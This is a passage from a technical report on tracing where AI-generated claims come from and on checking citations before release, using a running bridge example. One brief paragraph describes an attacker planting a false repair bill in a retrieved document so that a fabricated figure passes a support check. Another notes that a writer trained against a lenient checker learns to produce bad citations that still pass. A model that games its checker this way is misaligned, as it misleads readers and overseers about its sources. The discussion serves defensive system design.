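ContextCite, which removes random parts of the context to find the influential ones, scored 0.507 on the same Qwen model (95% interval 0.413 to 0.605), so its signal may be weak or absent. Removing a passage can have little visible effect if the model has memorized the fact, just as when another passage repeats it. Removing one passage at a time did slightly better, scoring from 0.541 to 0.667 across the six models.

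The most successful methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed value *v* with and without the passages, for example by computing

change = log p(v | question and passages) − log p(v | question alone).

Suppose the model gives "1962" a probability of 0.90 with the passages. If the probability is 0.80 without them, the log probability changes by ln(0.90 / 0.80) = 0.12, which suggests that the model relied on memory. If it is 0.02 without them, the change is ln(0.90 / 0.02) = 3.8, which suggests that the model needed the passages. Versions of this comparison had an average AUROC between 0.77 and 0.79. Applying it to the whole sentence lowered the average to 0.70 or less, because only one of about a dozen tokens carries the disputed value. A deployed detector would also have to find that token. When the detector had to score every number in the answer, its AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter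 model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Even the best signal is seriously flawed because it measures whether the model could produce a value without the passages, not whether it used them. The model could do this for 220 claims, all of which look suspicious by this measure. But when the researchers edited the passages, the model's output changed to match the edit in 191 of these cases and kept the original value in only 29. Within this group, the detector's AUROC was only 0.65. Of the 205 claims whose value the model could not produce alone, six came from memory.

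For those 191 claims, the model still writes the original year if someone removes the passages, which suggests that the passages were not necessary. But it writes the new year if someone changes them, which suggests that they determined the answer. In the original run, the passages and the model's memory agreed, so either could have produced the claim. As with the two fatal shots, there may be no single source. The substitution test does show that the passages override the model's memory when the two conflict.

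### When a warning is worth showing

An imperfect detector could still be useful if the system only flagged suspicious claims for the reader to check. Abbas and colleagues worked out when this pays. Let *b* be the share of claims that the system flags, and let *P* be the precision, the share of those flags that are correct. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost *c*. Each correct flag then saves *c*, so the average gain per claim is

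bPc − b(1 − P) = b[P(1 + c) − 1],

which is positive only when

P > 1 / (1 + c).

If both errors are equally bad, *c* is 1 and more than half of the flags have to be correct. None of the six models reached that level. The largest Qwen model had the highest precision, with 45% of its flags correct.

Precision is low mainly because claims from memory are uncommon. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the rest. It raises 41 correct flags and 92 false ones, so its precision is 31%. A detector can therefore rank claims reasonably well and still produce mostly false alarms.

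Weighting false flags and misses equally is a strict standard, though. A false flag makes a reader check a sound citation, while a miss leaves a false impression of where the claim came from. At a precision of 0.45, flagging reduces the weighted total of errors once a miss counts more than 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22 times as much as a false flag. When a miss counted three times as much, flagging reduced that total by 32% on the largest Qwen model, but by at most 7% on any other model, and not at all on three of them.

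At a ratio of five to one, the reduction on the largest Qwen model was 46%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every claim would also have produced a reduction. About one in five of the claims that the detector scored for this model came from memory, so flagging them all would have exceeded the 1/6 precision required at that ratio.

### Can memory be given a source?

Even if we know a claim came from the model's memory, we still don't know its original source. We could look for it in the training data, but most companies keep theirs private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches that data for phrases from a model's answer. The data for the largest OLMo model it covers contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

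OLMoTrace is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other. For each position in the answer, the tool finds where the rest of the answer would fall in the index. One of the entries next to that point has the longest exact match. OLMoTrace keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. In one example, it matched most of a sentence about the Space Needle being built for the 1962 World's Fair.

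Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the answer or as supporting citations. A match shows only that the words were in the training data. The model may have learned the date from a table, a translation or hundreds of other pages, and "The bridge opened in 1962" could match a document about a different bridge. To test whether one document caused a claim, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each answer.

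The lack of a match also doesn't show that a claim came from somewhere else. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks up the exact matches, so OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first for longer snippets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that exact matching also cannot explain answers that combine several sources, and gives translation, poetry and reasoning as examples. Exact matching could not explain the 28% overrun, for instance, even if all the figures had come from training.

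A more direct approach is to estimate which training passages influenced the model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) does this for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million passages. Its method, TrackStar, calculates how training on each passage would change the model's weights and selects passages whose changes resemble those from training on the fact in question. To check the results, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each selected passage and measured how much this raised the probability the model assigned to the fact.

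"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" reports that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that influence the model most. It compared a keyword search with TrackStar, a method that ranks training passages by their estimated influence on the model's output. The keyword search put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when the model was trained for one more step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the fact rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points with TrackStar's passages and only 0.83 with those from the keyword search. One influential passage for the claim that a man's native language was Dutch said only that he had been born in Amsterdam. The extra step is an imperfect test of origin because it measures a passage's effect on the model now, not its effect during the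 original training. The gap between influence and support also narrowed in larger models.

Developers could instead train a model to name its own sources. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) continued the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents with titles, adding generated questions and answers that linked facts to those titles. When the model cited a source, constrained decoding allowed only titles from the collection, so every cited title was real. However, only 24–33% of the citations were correct across four sets of questions, compared with 2–24% when the training only added titles to the documents.

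The 24% score comes from fictional documents written after the original model was trained. Each fact could ultimately have come from only one document, which the correct title identifies, so the score is a fairer test of origin than most. Even so, the model has learned to predict the source label for a remembered fact, rather than receiving a label that ordinary code carried along with the data.

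### Who needs to know the origin?

Support may be enough for someone checking a single fact. Worledge and colleagues list question answering and fact checking among the uses that need only supporting sources. A historian who remembers a date and then finds a reference for it has done nothing wrong, and readers judge the reference by what it contains. Similarly, if Document 1 is reliable, it confirms that the bridge opened in 1962 however the model came to write the sentence. If the model also learned the year from an independent source, the agreement makes the claim more credible. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim it did not produce.

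The stricter view is stronger when sources disagree. Suppose four retrieved passages give 1963, one gives 1962, and the model learned 1962 in training. It can cite the one passage that agrees, and a reader who checks the citation will find the year there and never see the other four passages. But this reader needs a search for conflicting evidence, which a system can run without a record of where the claim came from.

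The people who maintain the documents have a better reason to care where a claim came from, because if they correct the opening year in Document 1, they expect the answers to change. A model that relies on its memory may keep giving the old year. Abbas and colleagues' test most directly measures how often this happens.

Other purposes require knowing which source the claim came from. An author who wants payment for the use of a book has to show that the book contributed to the answer, since a book may state the same fact without having contributed anything. Under European data protection law, a person can ask a company to remove the influence of their data from a model. Worledge and colleagues note that a method that misses sources could make the company appear to have complied when it had not. An auditor looking for memorised text needs both an exact match in the training data and a sign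 that the matching document strongly influenced the output.

Security policies most clearly depend on origin. An attacker who plants a false repair bill in Document 3 also supplies a passage that supports the false figure. The figure would pass a support check, so a policy meant to stop the attack has to consider whether the figure came from a document that outsiders could edit.

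## Can every claim be checked before the answer is released?

For readers who only need to know whether a passage backs a claim, a system could put a checker between the model and the reader and release only what passes. The checker would not reveal where a claim came from, but it might stop unsupported claims from reaching anyone. Such a gate usually works in five steps:

1. **Split** the answer into separate claims.
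2. **Decontextualise** each claim, which means rewriting it so that it makes sense alone. "It closed in March 2021" becomes "The bridge closed in March 2021".
3. **Find evidence**, either in the cited passages or through a new search.
4. **Judge** whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. **Release** the text, rewrite it or withhold it.

Language models usually do the splitting, the rewriting and the judging.

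Security engineers require a gate to check every request, a property called complete mediation. For a written answer, this means the checker must judge every claim a reader could take from the text before the text is released. The five steps don't ensure this, because the checker judges only the claims from step 1, while the reader receives the original sentences, including any claims the splitter dropped.

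### How "because" gets past the gate

Suppose the bridge collection also contains Document 5, an inspection report that mentions light corrosion on the handrails. The answer still reads "It closed in March 2021 because of corrosion." A splitter could divide that sentence in several ways:

| Claims produced by the splitter | Checker's verdict | The causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge closed in March 2021." | Supported by Document 2 | Dropped |
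| "The bridge closed in March 2021." "The bridge had corrosion." | Supported by Documents 2 and 5 | Never checked |
| "The bridge closed in March 2021." "Corrosion caused the closure." | The first is supported, the second is not | Caught |

In the first two rows, the gate releases an unsupported claim even with a perfect checker. A prompt in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, gives the usual rule for combining verdicts, which is that a claim is supported if the document implies all its components. This rule is valid only if the components together mean the same as the original sentence. They nearly do in one of the paper's examples, which splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into parts that include the motorcycle being next to the doors, so the checker tests the relation between the two objects separately.

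Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, describe the failure in the second row as evidence that supports "nearby propositions" but not the claim they came from. Splitting claims too little also causes errors. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checking model tended to accept an unsplit claim with several parts on evidence for only some of them.

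### What splitters lose

Splitting became standard with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to score biographies written by language models. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a reference source supports. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that a short text can get a high score simply by making fewer claims. FActScore was built to measure texts, and a splitter that misses a few claims may barely change an average, but a gate using that splitter would let each missed claim through unchecked.

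Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured these gaps in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, which introduced Claimify, a splitter from Microsoft. Claimify first removes unverifiable content, such as opinions. It then tries to resolve any ambiguity using the question and the surrounding text, and finally writes self-contained claims. The researchers compared it with three other splitters on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout.

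| Splitter | Checkable details missed | Claims that follow from the answer | Claims harmed by missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12.4% | 99.0% | 19–20% |
| DnD | 7.8% | 89.1% | 21–22% |
| SAFE | 12.6% | 96.6% | 21–22% |
| VeriScore | 43.9% | 99.2% | 21–22% |

DnD missed the fewest checkable details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the answer, so a gate using it would also check claims the model never made. VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer, but it missed nearly half of the checkable details. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring. The researchers reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of its judgements about what the claims covered.

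For the last column, the researchers wrote a second version of each claim with the missing context restored, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts. In about 12–14% of cases the verdict changed. In the rest of the harmed cases both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, a splitter might reduce a sentence about Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the gate would approve the sentence and cite a source about the wrong person.

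When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid checking the wrong claim. But a discarded sentence hasn't been checked, so a system that checks claims before release has to withhold it or ask the model to rewrite it. If the system treated "no claims found" as a pass, the vaguest sentences would get through most easily.

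People who inspect split claims usually find them faithful to the original text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that needed context to be understood. But splitters differ greatly in how many claims they produce. Liu and colleagues got 5,198 claims with one splitter and 10,686 with another from the same 200 GPT-4 answers. An error rate per claim therefore means little unless the splitter is also named.

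### Splitting to search, then judging the whole

The best argument for splitting a sentence into separate claims is that it makes evidence easier to find. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. One search is unlikely to find both facts, but a separate search for each might.

Splitting claims into parts tends to make checking worse when the evidence is already at hand. Liu and colleagues tested this on ClearFacts, a cleaned collection of fact-checking examples. The large open model Qwen3.5-397B scored an F1 of 86.2 when judging whole claims and between 81.1 and 85.9 with three ways of splitting them. A smaller Qwen model scored 87.6 on whole claims and at most 83.5 on split ones. Splitting lowered the scores mainly because it made the checks too strict, since rejecting any one part meant rejecting the whole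 claim. The best splitting method, the team's own TriQua, attaches dates, places and causes to a core statement as separate qualifiers, so it would at least treat "because of corrosion" as a separate qualifier.

Dey and Collomosse found a larger loss when they forced claims into a fixed form with slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. On short claims from FEVER, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, one small model's accuracy fell by 27.6 points. Letting the number of parts vary with the claim avoided most of the loss. They also tried keeping the fixed slots and adding a last step, in which the model judged the full claim against the evidence it had collected. This step recovered about half of the loss in the ten comparisons where the slots had lowered accuracy.

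It makes sense for a gate to split the sentence to find evidence, then check the original sentence against everything found. The checker's input then includes the "because" that was lost in splitting, and no part of the sentence can bypass step 4. The checker may still fail to detect that the documents give no cause.

### How often checkers are right

*ClearFacts* exists because the older test sets were unreliable. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 benchmarks and discarded about 42% of them because the statement was ambiguous or impossible to verify without context. Of the 1,749 examples that remained, they examined 344 where models had disagreed with the human label and given plausible reasons. Only 68 of these were clear mistakes by the models, while 117 had the wrong human label and 159 were ambiguous. The reviewers spent about four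 minutes on each example and initially agreed on only 52% of them.

After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76.0 to 86.0, and MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for checking, fell from second place to fifth among nine. These models are old now, but faulty labels can still distort scores and rankings. The corrected scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers did not review examples where every model agreed with the label, even though the models and the label could all have been wrong.

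Newer checkers are good at catching planted errors but much worse at accepting sound citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 624 cited claims from one long report. They had altered about 60% of the claims with invented details, wrong dates, reversed causes and other errors. The models rejected about 86% or more of each type of altered claim, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that human reviewers had judged to support their claims. F1 scores for identifying supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between models were within the margin of error. The rates for sound citations are rough because only about 115 claims were supported, all in the same report.

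Performance also depends on what the checker has to work out:

- **Several sources.** Qwen3.5-397B scored 88.3 on AggreFact, the part of ClearFacts that combines 11 datasets of summaries, generated answers and other claims, but 83.9 on Hover, whose claims require several steps of reasoning, and 79.0 on CoverBench, which tests complex claims. MiniCheck also fell well behind the best model on Hover and CoverBench.
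- **Arithmetic.** About a tenth of the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues found depended on precision, such as whether a source that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000. The bridge overrun is 28.1%, so a strict checker might reject "28%". Code can do the division and apply a fixed rounding rule, which leaves the checker to judge only whether the two figures are comparable.
- **Negation.** Leung and colleagues' models caught almost all the claims that had been reversed. This is encouraging for "The bridge did not open in 1962", which Document 1 contradicts. It doesn't help much with "No other closure has been recorded", because no document contradicts that sentence.
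- **Hedged and partly true claims.** Understatements and mixtures of truth and error were among the hardest alterations to catch. "Corrosion may have contributed to the closure" is harder still, since a checker has to decide how much evidence a "may" requires.

Partially supported claims should have their own label, but models struggle to use it correctly. *Peerify* (2026) tests checkers that assign one of four labels to claims from peer reviews. On 300 claims labelled by hand, 107 of them partially supported, no checker scored above 0.38. The best checker scored highest partly because it overused the "partially supported" label.

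Two checkers with similar overall scores may also flag different claims. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same generated answers about scientific literature. The checkers reported between about 3% and 18% of citations as unsupported. When the researchers compared three of the checkers on 300 cited sentences, 60–80% of the citations that one checker flagged were accepted by another.

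### Hiding the evidence from the checker

A checker that already knows when a famous bridge opened may approve the year without relying on the cited passage at all. To detect this, a system can hide the passage and run the checker again. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, describe such a test for the steps of a model's written reasoning:

1. The model cites numbered stretches of text for each step.
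2. A checker gives the probability p₁ that the evidence supports the step.
3. Software replaces the cited text with the word "redacted", keeping the labels and layout, and the checker gives a new probability p₀.
4. The system compares the change from p₀ to p₁ with the change needed to reach a target confidence τ.

The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probabilities is

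KL(a ‖ b) = a · ln(a / b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)).

A step passes if KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is at least KL(τ ‖ p₀). With τ = 0.75, the value in the reported tests, and invented probabilities for the bridge, the results would be:

| Claim and cited document | p₀ | p₁ | Change | Change needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1962 (Document 1), obscure bridge | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.65 | 1.70 | Pass |
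| Closed because of corrosion (Document 2) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.19 | Flag |
| Opened in 1962 (Document 1), famous bridge | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.09 | Flag |

The test flags the last row even though Document 1 supports the claim by giving the year. The flag means only that this checker's verdict hardly depended on the document, so the verdict is poor evidence of support. The formula also ignores whether a passage raises or lowers the probability, so a passage that sharply lowers it can pass. The test therefore has to supplement the ordinary verdict.

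On an artificial task that required finding a value in a long text, the small model Mistral-7B's answers were right 99.5% of the time when their reasoning passed the check and 63.7% of the time when it did not. On reading-comprehension questions, where Llama-3.1-8B wrote the reasoning, the figures were 83% and 62%, but only 21% of answers passed. Withholding the rest would therefore block many correct answers. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that passing also does not prove that the model writing the reasoning used the evidence, because a model can write convincing reasoning after it has chosen an answer.

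### From error rates to released answers

Even a good checker lets through many long answers that contain a mistake. For example, suppose an answer has 40 claims, 4 of them unsupported, and the checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all four is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so about 34% of such answers would be released with at least one unsupported claim. The checker would also wrongly flag an average of 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 supported claims per answer.

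Checking claims before release is still worthwhile. Removing every flagged claim reduces the share of unsupported claims from 10% to about 1.2%. But for only 1% of such answers to be released with an unsupported claim, the checker would have to catch 99.7% of unsupported claims. Withholding every answer with a flag would be impractical, because even if all 40 claims were supported, 87% of answers would contain at least one false flag.

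None of the five checkers that Goo and colleagues tested matched the assumed rates on 208 human-labelled scientific claims. Putting the measured rates of three of them into the same calculation gives these results:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Answers releasing an unsupported claim | Sound claims flagged per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 90% | 5% | 34% | 1.8 |
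| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% | 91% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 28% | 19.4 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% | 11% | 27 |

DeBERTa-NLI, a small entailment checker, protects the reader best in this calculation, but it would remove three-quarters of the sound claims. The checkers differ mostly because they use different thresholds for flagging a claim. When compared at thresholds that caught the same share of unsupported claims, all three flagged similar numbers of sound ones. Among the newer models in Leung and colleagues' test, the one that rejected the fewest sound citations would still flag about seven of the 36.

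Goo and colleagues set the checker's threshold by conformal prediction, the calibration method that Sightline uses for source labels. They calibrate it on citations known to be unsupported. If new unsupported citations resemble these, the checker flags each with at least the chosen probability, such as 90%.

That condition failed in one of the researchers' own tests. The calibration examples paired claims with irrelevant passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. When the researchers applied the threshold to claims that people had judged unsupported by a passage on the right topic, the catch rate dropped from 90% to 37%. At that rate, 98% of the illustrative answers would release an unsupported claim. Recalibrating on harder examples restores the guarantee but flags more sound claims. The guarantee applies to individual citations, so the calculation for a whole answer stays the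 same even at 90%.

The calculation also assumes that the checker's misses are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose the four unsupported claims are so similar that the checker catches either all or none. Only 10% of answers would then contain a mistake, instead of 34%, but each of those would contain four, so the average would still be 0.4 released mistakes per answer.

A system can respond to a flagged claim by looking for a better source or rewriting the claim. Goo and colleagues found that a simple keyword search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time when one existed, but most of the claims flagged in real outputs had no supporting passage among those supplied. Keyword search also finds contradicting passages as readily as supporting ones, so their system moves the citation only after the checker has judged the new passage. Rewritten text has to go through the whole gate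 again because, as *CREDENCE* notes, a model that repairs one compound claim can create another.

Withholding a claim can also mislead readers. Suppose an answer said that the bridge closed in March 2021 and had since reopened. If the gate removed only the claim about the reopening, readers would reasonably conclude that the bridge was still closed.

### When writer and checker make the same mistakes

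The writer's mistakes are claims that a language model scored as plausible, and a checker built on a similar model may score them as plausible too. For example, if steel bridges usually close because of corrosion, both models may have learned to predict that cause. A catch rate measured on planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how many of the writer's own mistakes the checker catches. If the checker caught 60% of those mistakes instead of 90%, the share of illustrative answers with an unsupported claim would rise from 34% to 87%.

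Onweller and colleagues cite research showing that models acting as judges tend to favour their own output and longer answers. Using a checker from another company may not be enough. In Leung and colleagues' study, the two judges that agreed most were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.86. Their agreement with the human-reviewed labels was only 0.46 to 0.62, measured separately for relevance and support. The two judges evidently made many of the same mistakes, mostly rejecting sound citations, so averaging their verdicts would hardly help.

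Developers can make the problem worse by using the checker's verdict as the reward when they train the writer with reinforcement learning. If the checker is too lenient, the writer learns to produce the kinds of bad citation it accepts, while Leung and colleagues warn that too strict a checker may teach the writer to hedge or cite less. Either way, the pass rate rises but is no longer good evidence that the sources support the claims. Leung and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that gains from training against a weak judge did not carry over to a stronger panel of judges.

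Training against an imperfect checker can still help. Leung and colleagues also cite experiments in which a strong model improved under a weaker supervisor. The practical answer is to evaluate the finished model with a different checker and a set of human labels, both kept out of training. The checker also has to be recalibrated, because a writer trained against it makes different mistakes from those in the calibration set.

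### Letting the reader see each check

A system can show readers the result for each claim so that they can help judge the answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did this in PaperTrail, an interface for questions about scientific papers. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the claims from every paragraph of the papers. The system later extracts the claims from each answer in the same way and matches them to those in the papers. Clicking on a claim shows the matching claim and its evidence. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, which an ordinary gate would miss.

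Splitting answers into claims was imperfect here too, recovering 62% of the reference claims in one test set and 88% in another. Gemini also wrote the answers, split them and matched the claims, so these steps are likely to share errors.

Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers tested PaperTrail. Each edited two drafts written by Gemini about four papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an interface that linked sentences to passages. Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary links and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant difference. The amount of editing barely differed, with the finished texts scoring 0.73 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means no edits.

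With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more also edited its text less, with a correlation of 0.57. With PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06, so trust in the model no longer predicted how much people edited. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and a new question took around 90 seconds to answer. More than half mentioned the lack of time. Participants also rated PaperTrail less usable than ordinary links, at 4.48 against 5.05.

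The study measured how much people edited, not whether they removed unsupported claims, so careful corrections of a few words would barely change the result. It therefore doesn't show whether PaperTrail made the final texts more accurate. It does suggest that hurried readers won't reliably act on warnings, so if a system releases flagged claims with a warning, many of them will probably stay in the text.

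## How much of an answer can be written under structural control?

Checkers make mistakes that hurried readers don't reliably correct, so designers have good reason to limit how much text the model writes without structural control. Designs range from the strictest, where the model only chooses passages to copy, to the loosest, where it writes freely and attaches a record of its sources to each sentence.

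### Answers made of extracts

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system from KR Labs, replaces writing with extraction. A retriever finds passages in the usual way. An extractor, which can be a language model or a smaller classifier, marks the parts that help to answer the question, and the system shows the reader those parts word for word. For the bridge, the result might be:

> The bridge opened in 1962. The bridge closed in March 2021, with a repair budget of £3.2 million. The repairs cost £4.1 million.

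The answer no longer includes the cause or the claim of absence, because no document contains them. It also leaves out the overrun, so readers would have to work that out themselves.

The structure guarantees that every displayed word occurs in the stored text. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the system to more than 114,000 papers on language technology and called the result hallucination-free. The guarantee depends on the copying code and on the software that converted the PDFs to text and replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders.

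Text taken directly from a source can still give a wrong answer. One test query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. The retriever returned a passage with many statistics about a hate speech dataset, but none about downsampling. The best extractor correctly marked nothing, but four others marked irrelevant text, including tables of dataset sizes. A reader could easily mistake one of those sizes for the answer.

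Recski and colleagues tested how well extractors find the relevant text in 100 pairs of queries and passages. Their best extractor, a classifier with only 150 million parameters, found 45% of the words that people had highlighted as relevant, and 65% of the words it marked had been highlighted. Mistral Small, prompted to select more broadly, found 73% of the highlighted words, but only 34% of the words it marked had been highlighted. A designer must therefore choose between leaving out much of the answer and padding it with irrelevant text. These figures are rough, because the pairs come from just 20 queries and the researchers did the highlighting themselves.

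A list of extracts also reads badly. Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used a language model to draft a template for each question, then filled it with extracted sentences. Their system scored 42.01% in a shared task on answering patients' questions from medical records. Kadusabe (2025), in *DKITNLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, reports a score of 30.7% for the organisers' baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Kovacs and colleagues write that their method prevents hallucinations, but this holds only for the extracted sentences. A model-drafted template that began "The bridge closed for this reason:" would make a causal claim whatever sentence came next.

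### Sentences approved in advance

People can write the templates instead, as in the imagined bridge register, which has one fixed sentence for each field. A template T is sound for a field f if, for every value v, a record in which f equals v supports the sentence T(v). If every template is sound and the model can only choose among them, the record supports every sentence in the answer, however the model behaves. This guarantee is stronger than the one a citation slot gives because it also covers the words around the value.

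The template "It closed in {{ month_closed }}" is not sound, because "it" could refer to another bridge if the model put a different sentence first. The template has to repeat the bridge's name, which makes the text clumsy. Sentences that combine two facts need their own approval, since a word such as "despite" adds a claim. A register with 20 fields needs 20 templates for single facts and could need another 190 for pairs. Even with approved templates, the model still chooses which facts to leave out.

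When the documents are prose, the weak point is the step that fills the fields. Code can require each value to be an exact copy of text at a stated position in the document, but a person or a checker has to confirm that the text gives the opening year. They need to do this only once per document, not once per answer, which is practical for a stable collection but not for web pages the system has just found.

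### Figures computed by code

A template can also hold the result of a calculation:

overrun(budget, cost) = (cost − budget) / budget = (4.1 − 3.2) / 3.2 = 0.28125.

In SymGen, the model writes the formula. Letting the model choose only from functions that people have approved is safer. If each field also has a type, such as "budget" or "cost", the program can reject a call that swaps the two figures and would give −22%. The template needs one wording for overruns and another for savings.

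Code can also calculate how precise the result is. If the documents round to the nearest £0.1 million, the budget lies between £3.15 million and £3.25 million and the cost between £4.05 million and £4.15 million. The overrun could be from 25% to 32%, so the template should say "about 28%". A register could help check whether the budget and the bill cover the same repairs, by giving each repair project an identifier and requiring the two figures to share one.

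A calculator alone does not provide all this. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images using seven tools, including a calculator. Calculator results account for about a quarter of the records in their data that link a source to a claim by inference. But the model enters the calculator's inputs. If it entered a budget of 3.4 by mistake, the calculator would return 21%, the correct result for that input, and a citation to it would look sound. In a computed slot, code also fetches the inputs, so the label {2, 3} traces the result to the documents.

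### Writing from isolated passages

Many answers need sentences that nobody has approved in advance. A system can then control what the model reads instead of what it writes. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divided the work into three steps:

1. **Select.** The model copies relevant stretches of text, called spans, from the documents.
2. **Plan.** It sorts the spans into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
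3. **Write.** It writes each sentence from its group of spans and the sentences already written.

Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence, so the citation exists before the sentence does. Leaving aside the earlier sentences for now, the difference from citing afterwards is:

```
isolated:          s = M(question, C; W)
cited afterwards:  s = M(question, D; W), then C = cite(s, D)
```

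Here *s* is the sentence, M the model, W its weights, D all the retrieved documents and C the cited spans. If the model adds citations after writing the sentence, anything in D may have influenced it, whatever the model cites. With isolation, code keeps the rest of D out of the prompt, so editing those parts cannot change the sentence unless it changes which spans are selected. But the selection step reads all of D, which leaves the same implicit flow as regenerating an answer from permitted documents.

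The weights appear in both lines. Isolation makes some of their contributions easier to spot, but it doesn't keep them out. In one of Slobodkin and colleagues' examples, the cited text mentions only "the president", while the model's sentence names Obama. If the cited text had been the model's only input, the name would have to have come from its weights. When a fact is in both the cited text and the weights, such as a famous bridge's opening year, its source remains ambiguous.

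Placeholders would reduce this ambiguity. Before the model writes, code could replace the bridge's name with NAME_1 and the year with DATE_1, then restore them afterwards. Without the name, the model couldn't supply the opening date from its training data, but it could still attribute the closure to corrosion based on general patterns in that data.

The system that Slobodkin and colleagues tested most thoroughly did not isolate the spans. It marked them inside the documents and left the surrounding text in view. The researchers compared it with a baseline that cites whole documents as it writes, using a Gemini model from 2023 for both:

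| Human evaluation | Answers: spans first | Answers: baseline | Summaries: spans first | Summaries: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported by their citations | 94.4% | 87.6% | 79.9% | 89.3% |
| Time to check the citations | 35 s | 59 s | 22 s | 47 s |
| Fluency, out of 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | not rated | not rated |

Checking was faster mainly because there was less to read. The cited text averaged 48 tokens per answer sentence, compared with 2,153 for the baseline. But a sentence is also more likely to include details that its citation doesn't cover when the citation is short. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed were partly supported, and the details missing from the citation were usually in the same document sentence as the cited span or in the next one. A model that can see the text around a span will sometimes use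 it. Isolating the span would have prevented that, though the model might have supplied the missing details from its weights instead.

Only one model, a fine-tuned one with 447 million parameters, received just the spans as input. In the question-answering test, an automatic judge found 53% of its sentences supported, compared with 89% for the prompted system. The prompted system used a far larger model, so this doesn't show that limiting the input to the spans caused the difference.

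Slobodkin and colleagues also had Gemini write an answer first and then searched the documents for supporting passages. The same judge found support for only 50% of the sentences, although the citations were three times as long as those of the prompted system. On summaries the gap was small, at 68% against 73%. These results favour choosing the passages first, but they only measure whether the cited passages support a sentence, which doesn't establish that the sentence came from them.

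Isolation also conflicts with fluency. When the researchers hid the earlier sentences from the model, the text became less cohesive, and about 30% of 113 sentences were better with the earlier text in view. But if the model reads the earlier sentences, the join rule gives

label(sᵢ₊₁) = label(Cᵢ₊₁) ∪ label(s₁) ∪ … ∪ label(sᵢ),

and the last sentence carries the label of every document used so far. A designer who wants narrow labels has to accept some repetition. Selecting first is slower as well. The prompted system took about 50 seconds per summary, against 9 for the baseline, and about 10 seconds per answer, against 7.

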